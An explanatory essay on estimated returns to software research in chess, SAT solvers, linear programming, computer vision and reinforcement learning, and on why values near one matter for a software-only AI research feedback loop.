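# Why estimated returns to software research in narrow fields fall near or above one

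## What an estimate of research returns measures

Economists use the returns to research effort, r, to describe how much a technology improves as more work goes into improving it. For software, r is the number of times a program's efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research input. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated r for five dissimilar kinds of software, including a chess engine and image-recognition programs, and four of the five central estimates fell between 0.8 and 1.6. People disagree about why. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) takes the estimates as rough evidence of how quickly software ideas get harder to find. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, where Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho did their work, raises the possibility that better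 hardware made some of the software gains possible. A forum post, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, emphasises weak data and badly specified models.

### The Jones law

The equation behind these estimates comes from the economics of growth. Several well-known models of the early 1990s made an economy's growth rate proportional to its number of researchers, so permanently doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this prediction conflicts with the record of the industrialised economies, and proposed a modified model that fits the record. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that US research effort had grown by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while productivity growth stayed roughly level or fell.

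The Jones law, in the form that Erdil and colleagues apply to software, is

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is software efficiency, the factor by which a program reduces the computation (or, in some fields, data) that an earlier program needed to reach the same performance. If a 2020 program matches a 2010 program with an eighth of the computation, A has gone from 1 to 8, or three doublings. The left side of the equation is the growth rate of A, its proportional change per unit of time. Growth economists use proportional changes because they usually treat an idea as improving a technology by a certain percentage, so a steady flow of ideas produces exponential growth. Bloom and colleagues admit that this is more a convenient definition than a discovery about ideas.

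I is research input, measured by whatever data on effort the economist can find, such as the number of people who publish on a subject or the number of tests that a chess engine's developers run. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace and makes the units match. It does not affect r.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly the pace of improvement responds to more input at a given moment. Doubling the number of researchers makes efficiency grow twice as fast if λ is 1, but only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5. One reason λ might be below 1 is what economists call the "stepping on toes" effect, in which researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's results or find that the problem does not divide neatly among them.

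The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvement gets harder as efficiency rises. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate the same team can achieve. If β is 0, improvement never gets harder and a team of constant size can produce exponential growth forever, as the models of the early 1990s implied.

The returns to research effort combine the two exponents:

r = λ/β

Suppose research input doubles and efficiency ends up four times higher than it would otherwise have been. That is two doublings of efficiency for one doubling of input, so r is 2. If efficiency were only twice as high, r would be 1, and if it were about 1.4 times as high (half a doubling), r would be 0.5.

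The ratio of the exponents gives this number because integrating the Jones law over time shows that A^β grows by an amount proportional to the running total of I^λ. If two fields are identical except that one has twice the research input of the other every year, the running total is 2^λ times as large in the bigger field. Once A is far above its starting level in both fields, A^β is therefore also 2^λ times as large in the bigger field, and A is 2^(λ/β) times as large, which is r doublings. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, A is four times as large. The definition of r includes the phrase "in the long run" because the gap between the fields is still small soon after the extra researchers arrive and takes time to reach this size.

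Eth and Davidson define r a little differently, as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. The two definitions are equivalent when λ is 1, because the running total in the integrated law is then the research done to date. They are also equivalent when research input has been growing at a constant rate for a long time, because the total to date then grows at the same rate as the yearly input. They can give different values in a field whose input has fluctuated.

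### Dividing the growth rates

Fitting the whole law to data takes a fairly detailed history of both A and I, and few fields have one. There is a much quicker estimate, the growth-rate ratio. Write g_A for the growth rate of efficiency and g_I for the growth rate of research input, and suppose that g_A is constant. Then:

1. The right side of the Jones law must be constant too: θ A^(−β) I^λ = g_A.
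2. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives −β g_A + λ g_I = 0.
3. Rearranging gives λ/β = g_A/g_I, and λ/β is r.

So if a field's efficiency doubles every two years while its research input doubles every four, r is 2.

The derivation assumes that g_A is constant. The equation in the second line then requires g_I to be constant too, a condition economists call a steady state. Outside a steady state, the growth-rate ratio can be badly wrong. If a field's headcount stops growing, its software continues to improve, but more and more slowly, so the ratio divides a positive number by zero even though λ and β have not changed. When hiring suddenly surges, input rises before efficiency catches up, and the ratio comes out too low.

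This problem also arises in practice. For the chess engine Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues found that the ratio was almost three times as large as the r they got from fitting the full law. They also show that the ratio is a fairly safe shortcut when input rises throughout the period and λ is large. The ratio ignores the older history of input. That history hardly matters when λ is large, because the most recent and highest levels of input then get most of the weight in the running total, but it does matter when λ is small.

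In a steady state, where efficiency and input both grow exponentially, the data determine r but not λ and β separately. A field with λ at 1 and β at 0.5 can't be distinguished from one with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25.

### Why one is the threshold

Much of the interest in r comes from a scenario in which AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of hardware. In this software-only feedback loop, each improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or run them faster, and those researchers produce the next improvement.

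Eth and Davidson illustrate r, the measure of returns to research, with a toy model. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two researchers also finish it in two months, and the chips then run four. If the doubling after that takes eight papers, it takes two months as well. Progress is exponential as long as each doubling requires exactly twice as much research as the one before, which corresponds to r = 1. Progress slows down if the required research more than doubles each time, and speeds up if it less than doubles.

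The same result follows from the Jones law. Epoch AI set research input equal to the efficiency of the AI systems multiplied by the stock of computing hardware, c, so that I = cA. Substituting this gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

Now the growth rate of A depends on A alone, and the shape of A's path depends only on the sign of λ − β. If r is greater than one, λ exceeds β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and A reaches infinity in a finite time. No real program could do this, but the model contains nothing to stop the acceleration, so physical limits or something else outside the model would have to. If r equals one, the exponent is zero and growth is exponential. If r is less than one, efficiency keeps rising but its growth rate keeps falling.

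The model holds hardware constant, but if the stock of chips also grows, progress can accelerate at an r below the threshold. It also treats thinking as the only input to research. Epoch AI point out that experiments probably drive a good deal of software progress too, and that better software may not greatly reduce the resources they need. If it doesn't, the model overstates how easily the feedback could make progress accelerate.

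In a field where people do the research, growth does not change abruptly as r passes one. A better chess engine does not create more chess programmers, so research input grows at whatever rate money and interest allow. In a steady state, efficiency grows at r times that rate, which is slightly slower than input when r is 0.9 and slightly faster when r is 1.1. Jones, in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, describes a relation of this kind as the essence of "semi-endogenous" growth theory, in which long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows. All the estimates discussed here come from fields where people did the research, so the threshold at one cannot explain why they are close to it. The threshold has no effect until the software starts to supply its own researchers.

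### What the programs do

A chess engine looks ahead through possible continuations, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move that comes out best. A more efficient engine plays equally well with less computing time. Stockfish is open-source and one of the strongest engines. Developers track its strength in Elo points, a rating based on the results of games. Elo points can't be used directly in the Jones law, because the law requires a quantity that should eventually grow exponentially when research input does. Erdil and colleagues therefore convert each gain in rating into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. By their formula, about 99 Elo points count as one doubling of efficiency.

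A SAT solver takes a logical formula with true-or-false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. Chip designers use SAT solvers to check circuits for errors. A more efficient solver solves the same formulas in less computing time.

Linear programming solvers find the best plan under a set of limits when every cost and limit is linear, so that twice as much of an ingredient costs twice as much and takes up twice the space. A refinery might use one to decide how much of each kind of crude oil to buy. A more efficient solver reaches the same best plan with less computation. A single efficiency figure for either sort of solver is an average over many problems, and it can hide large differences between them. For example, solvers have improved much faster on some SAT formulas than on others.

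An image classifier learns from labelled photographs to identify what a new photograph shows. A more efficient classifier may need less computation to train to a given accuracy, or less computation to run once trained. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's measurements of both. The computation needed to train a classifier to a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, and the computation needed to run one fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017.

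The fifth field is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, for instance by playing the same Atari game repeatedly. In this field, a more efficient program needs less data, meaning less practice, to reach a given score.

Software-only feedback depends most directly on how efficiently a system runs, since that determines how many AI researchers can run on a given set of chips. The estimate of r for image classifiers uses training efficiency and the one for reinforcement learning uses data efficiency, so, as Epoch AI acknowledge, neither exactly matches the model in which r = 1 is the threshold. Eth and Davidson still accept training efficiency as a rough substitute, mainly because in OpenAI's measurements training and running efficiency doubled at almost the same pace, every 16 months and every 15 months respectively. These measurements give some support, but they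 cover one kind of program over a few years, and equal growth in efficiency implies equal r only if the same research effort produced both.

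## The published estimates and whether they cluster

Erdil and colleagues used two methods to estimate r. For chess, they fitted the whole Jones law because Stockfish has by far the best records, with 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024. For each of the other four fields, they had only a single average rate of improvement, too little to determine λ and β, so they used Bayesian statistics. They began with a prior, the spread of values of r they considered plausible before using the data, and used that one rate to narrow it to a posterior, the spread still plausible afterwards. The prior was very wide, with a median of one and 90% of its weight between 0.027 and 37.5.

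| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval | Growth-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |

The central estimate is the best fit to the data for chess and the posterior median for the other fields. The growth-rate ratio is higher than the central estimate in every field, though the two are nearly equal in computer vision.

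The intervals are wide. Vision has the narrowest of the four, with half of its posterior between 1.24 and 1.60. For linear programming, the middle half runs from 0.68 to 1.51, and the probability that r is below one is slightly under 50%. These intervals also assume that the model is correct. Erdil and colleagues warn that nobody can check how well a model fits a single data point, so the real uncertainty is larger.

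### Doubling times and author counts

Erdil and colleagues took one efficiency doubling time per field from earlier research. Image classifiers doubled in training efficiency every 9 months between 2012 and 2022, and reinforcement learning programs doubled in data efficiency every 11 months between 2015 and 2019. SAT solvers doubled in speed every two years between 1997 and 2018, and linear programming solvers every 6.3 years between 1998 and 2018. The image classifier figure comes from a statistical model and is much shorter than the 16 months that OpenAI measured. The SAT figure is a rough inference from the pace of hardware progress.

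Doubling times also depend on the score a program must reach, and for Atari games Eth and Davidson quote a range from 10 to 18 months. With the same growth in research input, a doubling time of 18 months would lower the growth-rate ratio for reinforcement learning from 1.66 to about 1.0.

Erdil and colleagues measured research input by counting the different authors who had published under the relevant subject label in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. They used one label each for SAT solvers, linear programming and reinforcement learning. For vision, a paper had to carry both the "computer vision" and "deep learning" labels.

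The double label probably has a large effect on r. Deep learning for vision was a small subject in 2012, so the count starts low and then grows very fast. A count of everyone who published on computer vision would probably have grown more slowly and given a higher r. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to such choices and that they have too little data to pick the best one. An author count also gives someone with one paper on a subject the same weight as someone who works on nothing else.

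For chess they used the number of tests that Stockfish's developers complete per day on a shared system called Fishtest.

### The linear programming study

The linear programming rate comes from *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, by Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022). They examined how much solvers had improved over that period and how much of the improvement came from software. They studied both linear programming and mixed-integer programming, a harder form in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of planes an airline assigns to a route.

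For linear programming, Koch and colleagues gathered three solvers released between 2000 and 2003 and five released between 2017 and 2020. They ran them all on the same modern desktop processor, so faster hardware could not explain any difference in speed. The fastest solver varies greatly from problem to problem. In an earlier round of tests, three leading solvers had about the same average time, but on a single problem the fastest could be a thousand times faster than the slowest. The researchers therefore compared the shortest time any old solver took on each problem with the shortest time any new one took. They drew most of the linear programs from a public benchmark set and left out problems that the old solvers finished in under ten seconds or the new ones in under one.

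On average the new solvers were about nine times faster than the old ones on linear programs and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer problems. Hardware contributed a further 21-fold speedup on average, measured by running one old solver on 33 linear programs on both a Pentium III, a common processor around 2001, and the modern machine. The hardware speedup on individual problems ranged from 16 to 47 times. Hardware and software gains multiply, so a linear program that took three hours in 2001 took about a minute in 2020.

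Koch and colleagues describe theoretical progress in linear programming over these two decades as quite limited. Many of the gains came from engineering. Solvers got better at handling tables of numbers that are almost all zeros, and at simplifying problems before solving them. Often a particular algorithm in a particular solver did not get faster, and the gain came from having a better choice of algorithms.

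The ninefold figure could be too high or too low. Leaving out easy problems raises the measured speed-up, and a short time limit lowers it. Developers tuned the newer solvers on public benchmarks, which makes them look better than they would on unfamiliar problems. The newer solvers also use processor features that did not exist when the older ones were written, so part of the software gain depends on hardware. But an average speed-up leaves out problems that were once unsolvable and can now be solved. In 2008 no solver could handle a particular test problem with 29 million variables. The following year a solver finished it in 139 days, and a more recent one took 16.5 hours on a large server.

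A ninefold gain in twenty years is slow compared with other measurements in this and related fields. Koch and colleagues cite earlier work by Bixby and others, who credited software with a thousandfold speed-up of linear programming between 1987 and 2001. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the OpenAI study that also measured image classifiers, plots Bixby's later results for mixed-integer problems. The plot shows solver speed doubling every 13 months for 21 years. Hernandez and Brown caution that Bixby ran a company that sold such a solver and had a reason to show large gains.

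These differences affect the estimate of r. If the number of authors grew as slowly in the earlier decades as later, Bixby's two rates would give growth-rate ratios of about 7 and 9. Even within the period Koch and colleagues studied, the fiftyfold gain on mixed-integer problems would give a ratio of 2.7 for the same growth in authors. The published ratio of 1.51 therefore reflects a period of fairly slow progress and the slower-improving of two closely related tasks.

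Erdil and colleagues also date the record from 1998 to 2018, about two years too early for the solvers that Koch and colleagues compared, but with growth this slow the error is probably small. The end date may matter more. In 2020, as far as Koch and colleagues knew, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI systems. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists the growing use of GPUs on linear programs as a source of continuing progress.

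### Go

The board game Go would be a natural sixth field, but neither Erdil and colleagues nor Eth and Davidson give an r for it. There are decades of evidence on how well Go programs played, but no record of the research that went into them.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected the ratings of Go programs and found that they improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a unit of skill. If one player is three stones stronger than another, a head start of three stones on the board makes the game roughly even. Until 2000, the program that won a competition called the Ing Cup was given a head start against strong teenage players. The head start that programs needed shrank by a little under one stone a year, but unevenly. It fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change during another three. Later ratings come from an online Go server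 and are more reliable because programs regularly played people there.

Part of this improvement came from faster computers. In tests with two Go programs, each doubling of computation added about 100 Elo points, and the gain shrank as the programs got stronger. Grace concluded that hardware could account for about half of the progress.

This is enough for a very rough calculation. If software contributed as much as hardware, and hardware doubled every two years, the efficiency of Go software doubled about fifteen times in thirty years. An r of 1.5 would then require ten doublings of research input, or a thousandfold increase. Grace lists fourteen Go programs, nine written by one or two people and the rest by university groups. With so few programmers, a thousandfold increase would imply fewer than one in the early 1980s. A count of Go programmers would therefore probably give an r well above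 1.5.

Such a count would be hard to make and interpret. Grace points out that even when one person owns a game-playing program, it is unclear how much time that person spends on it and how many of the ideas come from a larger community.

Grace's ratings also stop in 2013. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player. Hernandez and Brown estimated training efficiency for this later period by comparing AlphaGo Zero with AlphaZero, a successor that appeared about a year later. AlphaZero's full training used 4.4 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero's, and AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. Together these make an eightfold gain, or a doubling every four months.

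Hernandez and Brown flag this figure as a special case because it covers about a year and mostly reflects the work of one research group. It also measures the compute needed to train a program, whereas Grace's ratings measure how well programs play. An eightfold gain is three doublings, so r would be 1.5 if DeepMind's research effort on these programs had quadrupled in that year, and 3 if it had doubled. Without a record of that effort, we can't tell from the four-month figure which value is closer.

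### Testing for a cluster

Four of the five estimates in the table cluster between 0.8 and 1.6, but the fifth, for SAT solvers, is more than four times the lowest. The geometric mean, which suits ratios because it treats half and double as equally far from one, is about 1.5 for all five estimates and about 1.2 without SAT solvers.

Which fields cluster also depends on the column. SAT solvers are the only outlier among the central estimates. Among the growth-rate ratios, chess is an outlier too, at 2.4. The ratios for vision, linear programming and reinforcement learning range from 1.45 to 1.66, closer together than their central estimates.

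All five fields could share the same r, with the differences between estimates due to noise, but the estimates are so imprecise that r could also differ severalfold between fields. No single value fits inside all five 90% intervals. A standard error of 0.15 gives chess an interval of about 0.58 to 1.07, while the interval for SAT solvers starts at 1.28. Values between 0.82 and 1.07 fit every field except SAT solvers, and values between 1.28 and 2.42 fit every field except chess. Missing one interval is weak evidence against a shared r, because even if all five intervals were accurate and independent, a shared value would fall outside at least one of them about 40% of the time.

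The published interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above one, with less than a 5% chance that r is below 1.28. The intervals for vision, reinforcement learning and linear programming all include one. Epoch AI says in its summary of the research that the medians above one are not statistically significant in any of the four fields, which does not match the published interval for SAT solvers.

There is still good reason to distrust the SAT estimate. A doubling every two years means that solvers get 41% faster each year, but Grace found improvements of only 5 to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem, in public SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011. Combined with the growth in authors that Erdil and colleagues used, those rates would give a growth-rate ratio between about 0.6 and 1.7. A different measure of SAT progress might therefore remove the clearest exception to the cluster, just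 as counting mixed-integer problems might move linear programming out of it.

### The wider economy and computer hardware

Whether a fourfold spread counts as a cluster depends partly on how much r varies elsewhere. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues measured output as total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They measured research input as spending on research and other intellectual property, divided by the wages of highly educated workers. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so the ratio of their growth rates was 0.27. Bloom and colleagues estimated r at about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones law to the same data and got about 0.25. At these values, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only 19 to 25%.

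The estimate for the economy has a serious weakness. Productivity and research input rose together so steadily that Erdil and colleagues could not confirm that research input had any effect on productivity. In their test, a relationship at least this strong would appear about 13% of the time even if there were no effect. The low estimate of r is reasonably precise only if we assume, on other grounds, that this kind of research drives productivity.

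Estimates for computer hardware are at the other extreme. Eth and Davidson cite earlier work by Davidson that put r at about 7 for hardware historically and about 5 for GPUs between 2006 and 2022. Both figures are the number of times the cost of computing halved for each doubling of cumulative research spending, so they may not be strictly comparable with the software estimates. Eth and Davidson say the figures may also be somewhat too high.

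They also offer a rough value of 4 for algorithms in general. They divide the median improvement across many classes of algorithm, 28% a year, by the growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year. They advise taking the result with "an especially large grain of salt".

The software estimates thus fall between those for the economy and those for hardware, which differ by a factor of at least fifteen. Four of the software fields range from 0.83 to 1.58, a small spread compared with that gap. SAT solvers fit in less well, since their estimate of 3.54 is closer to hardware than to any other software field in the table. The comparison is loose, because doubling a solver's speed is a very different achievement from doubling a country's productivity.

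### The growth rates behind the ratios

The growth-rate ratios show a more striking pattern than the central estimates. Erdil and colleagues do not list how fast the number of authors grew in each field, but it can be calculated from their other figures. Dividing 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the doubling time in years gives the yearly growth rate of efficiency. Dividing that by the growth-rate ratio gives the yearly growth rate of the number of authors.

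| Field | Doubling time of efficiency | Efficiency growth per year | Author growth per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 0.92 | 0.64 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 0.76 | 0.46 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 0.35 | 0.08 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1.51 |

These are logarithmic growth rates, which are close to ordinary percentages only when they are small. A rate of 0.07 means about 7 or 8% more authors each year, but a rate of 0.64 means about 90% more. At that higher rate, the number of authors grows nearly 600-fold over the ten years of the vision record, whereas the number in linear programming grew only about fourfold in twenty years.

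Efficiency and the number of authors both grew more than eight times as fast in computer vision as in linear programming. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of authors gives about 1.5 in both fields, and a similar figure in reinforcement learning. The ratio is higher for SAT solvers, where the number of authors grew almost as slowly as in linear programming but efficiency grew about three times as fast.

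The four actual ratios run from 1.45 to 4.17, a much narrower range than the arithmetic allows. Linear programming's slow improvement combined with vision's fast growth in authors would have given a ratio of 0.17, while vision's fast improvement combined with linear programming's slow growth in authors would have given almost 13.

The fields also rank in the same order in both columns. Vision has the fastest growth in efficiency and in authors, followed by reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. If the two growth rates were unrelated, the four fields would rank in the same order one time in 24. Chess fits the order too, since Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its tests by 23%, which puts it between reinforcement learning and SAT solvers on both measures.

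The matching order is not very surprising, because people tend to join a field when it is making fast progress. The similar ratios are harder to explain. In three of the four fields, efficiency grew about one and a half times as fast as the number of authors, even though growth rates differ about eightfold across the three. This could be a coincidence, since there are only four fields and it is easy to pick out the three that agree after seeing the results.

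## Explanation one: software ideas are plentiful

The estimates may be about right, because good ideas for improving software run out slowly. Eth and Davidson hold roughly this view, with many reservations. Before allowing for fixed hardware, they estimate that r for AI software is about 1 to 4, higher than most published figures.

Proponents of this explanation accept that researchers find the easier ideas first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. The disagreement is over how much more. To double its efficiency, a field must multiply its total work to date by ten if r is 0.3, roughly the figure for the whole economy, but by only 1.6 if r is 1.5.

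### Why gains multiply

Like the growth economists, Eth and Davidson treat each idea as a proportional gain. If simplifying a problem halves a solver's work, and a faster method then halves the work that remains, the solver is four times faster. But gains don't always multiply. Two changes to a chess engine may both save time by skipping the same bad moves, so the second adds little.

By the same reasoning, Eth and Davidson think the published figures are too low for AI. Developers can train a language model more efficiently, improve it after training, and store its numbers less precisely so that it runs faster. When these improvements multiply, their growth rates add, which raises r if the number of researchers grows no faster than before. They suggest this could as much as double r.

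Eth and Davidson suggest up to another factor of two for new capabilities. An efficiency measure holds the task fixed, so it misses the value of a program that can do something new. For example, OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold useful conversations, and they ask how anyone could put a number on that improvement.

Forethought, the research group that published Eth and Davidson's work, puts numbers on these adjustments in a 2025 follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The paper starts from 1.4, the estimate for computer vision, and doubles it because more efficient training also produces more capable systems. The factor of two is a compromise between 1.7, based on small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, based on studies of human productivity. The paper then raises r to about 4 to account for improvements made after training,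 before applying several reductions.

These adjustments depend heavily on judgement, and they concern the r that matters for AI doing AI research. They can't explain the values of the five published estimates, which leave these gains out.

### Cheap copying and cheap tests

A developer can change a few lines of a program, run it on a set of stored problems, and often learn within hours whether the change helped. If it did, every user can have a copy of the improved program at almost no cost, and no factory is needed to produce it.

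This helps explain why software improves quickly, but a fast pace is different from a high r. If the cost of every test halved once, researchers would get through more ideas each year, which would raise θ in the Jones law but leave r unchanged. Cheap testing raises r only if tests keep getting cheaper as the software improves. Eth and Davidson think this could happen in AI. If better algorithms let researchers train a system the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments on that scale.

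Estimates of r for computer hardware are about 5 to 7, even though chip designers depend on factories and on slow, costly trials. These estimates are hard to explain if cheap tests are the main reason for high returns.

Hanson (2013), in *Why Do Algorithms Gain Like Chips?*, suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but that most are hard to explore until computers improve. If so, counting researchers would leave out much of what determines how fast algorithms improve.

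### Logarithmic returns

A steady flow of ideas produces exponential growth, but we can't infer from this how much work it takes to keep the flow steady. Eth and Davidson draw on a general argument from Cotton-Barratt's *Theory behind logarithmic returns* (2014).

Cotton-Barratt imagined a field with many separate problems, each of which needs solving only once. In this field, difficulty is spread roughly evenly over several powers of ten, so about as many problems take 10 to 100 days to solve as take 100 to 1,000. Hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones, and no single problem is worth vastly more than the rest.

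Suppose people solve the easiest problems first. After the problems that take 10 to 100 days come those that take 100 to 1,000, which are about as numerous but take ten times as much work. Each tenfold increase in total work therefore yields roughly the same benefit as the last, and so each doubling also yields a roughly constant, smaller benefit. Cotton-Barratt called this the law of logarithmic returns.

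A constant r follows if each solved problem also multiplies efficiency by a typical factor. In the table below, each idea takes twice as much work as the one before. The last three columns show a program's efficiency if each idea multiplies it by 1.41, 2 or 4.

| Idea | Months of work | Total months | Efficiency (×1.41 each) | Efficiency (×2 each) | Efficiency (×4 each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
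| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2nd | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3rd | 4 | 7 | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 4th | 8 | 15 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 5th | 16 | 31 | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 6th | 32 | 63 | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

After the first few ideas, each new one roughly doubles the total work. That doubling brings half a doubling of efficiency if ideas multiply it by 1.41, one doubling if they multiply it by 2, and two if they multiply it by 4. So r is about 0.5, 1 or 2, and it would stay there however long the table became. More generally, if each idea is h times as hard as the last and multiplies efficiency by s, then

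r = log s / log h

In the formula, "plentiful" means that a field has many ideas within each doubling of difficulty. Having twice as many ideas at every level of difficulty would double r, but making every idea half as hard would not change it.

The argument doesn't require people to know which problems are easiest. Cotton-Barratt also considered people who always pick the problem with the best ratio of benefit to work, and people who know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. Returns were still roughly logarithmic, though they sometimes fell more slowly when people worked on every problem at once. In one example with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, doubling total work from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the value of further work by a factor of 1.4, whereas the logarithmic law implies a factor of 2. Cotton-Barratt suspected that the slower fall was mostly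 an artefact of the model, in which effort becomes more concentrated as problems run out, whereas real fields usually open up new questions as they grow.

The approximation is worst near the beginning and end of a field, and it fails if one discovery dwarfs all the others. In a companion post, *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) cited drug approvals and the history of research, among other data, as support for the approximation. Eth and Davidson point to solar panels and transistors, whose costs fell by a fairly constant proportion each time the total number ever made doubled. They acknowledge that this evidence mostly concerns production, not research, and that some other relationship might describe software better.

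### How fast algorithms improve

Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) provides much broader evidence than the five fields do. They collected 57 textbooks from eleven areas of computer science, choosing one per area for each decade since the 1960s where one existed. They used these to list 113 algorithm families, each made up of all the algorithms that solve the same problem exactly, such as sorting a list. They then searched more than a thousand research papers for improvements.

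Sherry and Thompson measured an algorithm by how its worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. For a million items, replacing an algorithm that takes about n² steps with one that takes about n log n cuts the number of steps from a trillion to roughly 20 million, a 50,000-fold improvement. They converted such improvements into average yearly rates.

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because someone replaced an exponential-time method with one whose running time grew far more slowly. The median family improved by 6% a year for inputs of a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion.

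Progress came in rare, large jumps. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. One problem is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list of n numbers. In 1977 the known method took about n³ steps, and by 1982 researchers had reduced this to about n. No algorithm can improve on that growth rate, because it has to read the whole list.

This is mixed evidence for plentiful ideas. Many of the algorithm families that did not improve may already have had the best possible algorithm, but Sherry and Thompson think others may have received little attention or may involve very hard problems. Rare jumps also don't look much like a steady flow of ideas. However, a large program such as a linear programming solver combines many algorithms, so its overall progress can be smoother than that of any one of them. It also gains from engineering that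 Sherry and Thompson left out, such as spreading work across several processors. Their study covers only problems with exact, provable answers, which excludes chess engines and image classifiers.

### From 28% a year to an r of 4

Eth and Davidson get their rough value of 4 for algorithms in general by dividing this 28% by research input growth of about 7% a year. The 7% is based on US data from 1970 to 2014, when the number of programming jobs grew about 12-fold, bachelor's degrees in computer science about 25-fold, and master's degrees about 20-fold.

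The result depends heavily on problem size. The same division gives about 2.1 for inputs of a million items and 0.9 for inputs of a thousand. Eth and Davidson chose the largest size because AI systems use very large datasets, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn about AI. Their figure of 4 is only one of several equally defensible estimates for algorithms in general.

The number of programmers is also a poor measure of research input, because most programmers don't invent algorithms. The number of people who do may have grown at a very different rate, and they spread their efforts over more and more problems. If the number working on a typical problem grew by only 3% a year, the ratio would be above 9.

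Timing, however, pushes the estimate upward. Sherry and Thompson found that progress had slowed, so the data don't come from a steady state. Researchers improved 34% of the already known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. If research input kept growing at a constant rate while efficiency growth fell, the Jones law implies that the ratio is higher than the true r.

The algorithm families also vary widely around the median. With the same 7% growth in research input, r would be close to zero for nearly half of them and above 30 for the fastest-improving 14%.

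### New algorithms for old problems

In 2026 researchers found better algorithms for several problems that had been studied for decades, often with AI doing much of the work. One was the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, give a method that takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls this a huge open problem and quotes their statement that an AI model generated the main ideas. Two days later, Gholami and Hajiaghayi (2026), in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost*, posted a method that finds shortest routes through a network in time almost proportional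 to its size.

These results are good evidence that ideas remained where decades of work had failed to find them. We can learn very little about r from them, partly because a famous theoretical advance can leave measured efficiency almost unchanged. The best earlier spanning tree method without random choices dates from 2000, and it took slightly longer than time proportional to the network's size. *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* points out that the extra factor is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist. Even if users got the whole fourfold gain, that would be two doublings in 26 years, or about 5% a year. They may get nothing, since a method using random choices had already reached proportional time in 1995.

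The gap between theory and measured efficiency is far larger for SAT, one of the five fields with a published r. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve the hardest formulas must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is faster than trying every combination only for formulas with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large, so a record of SAT solver speeds would show no change.

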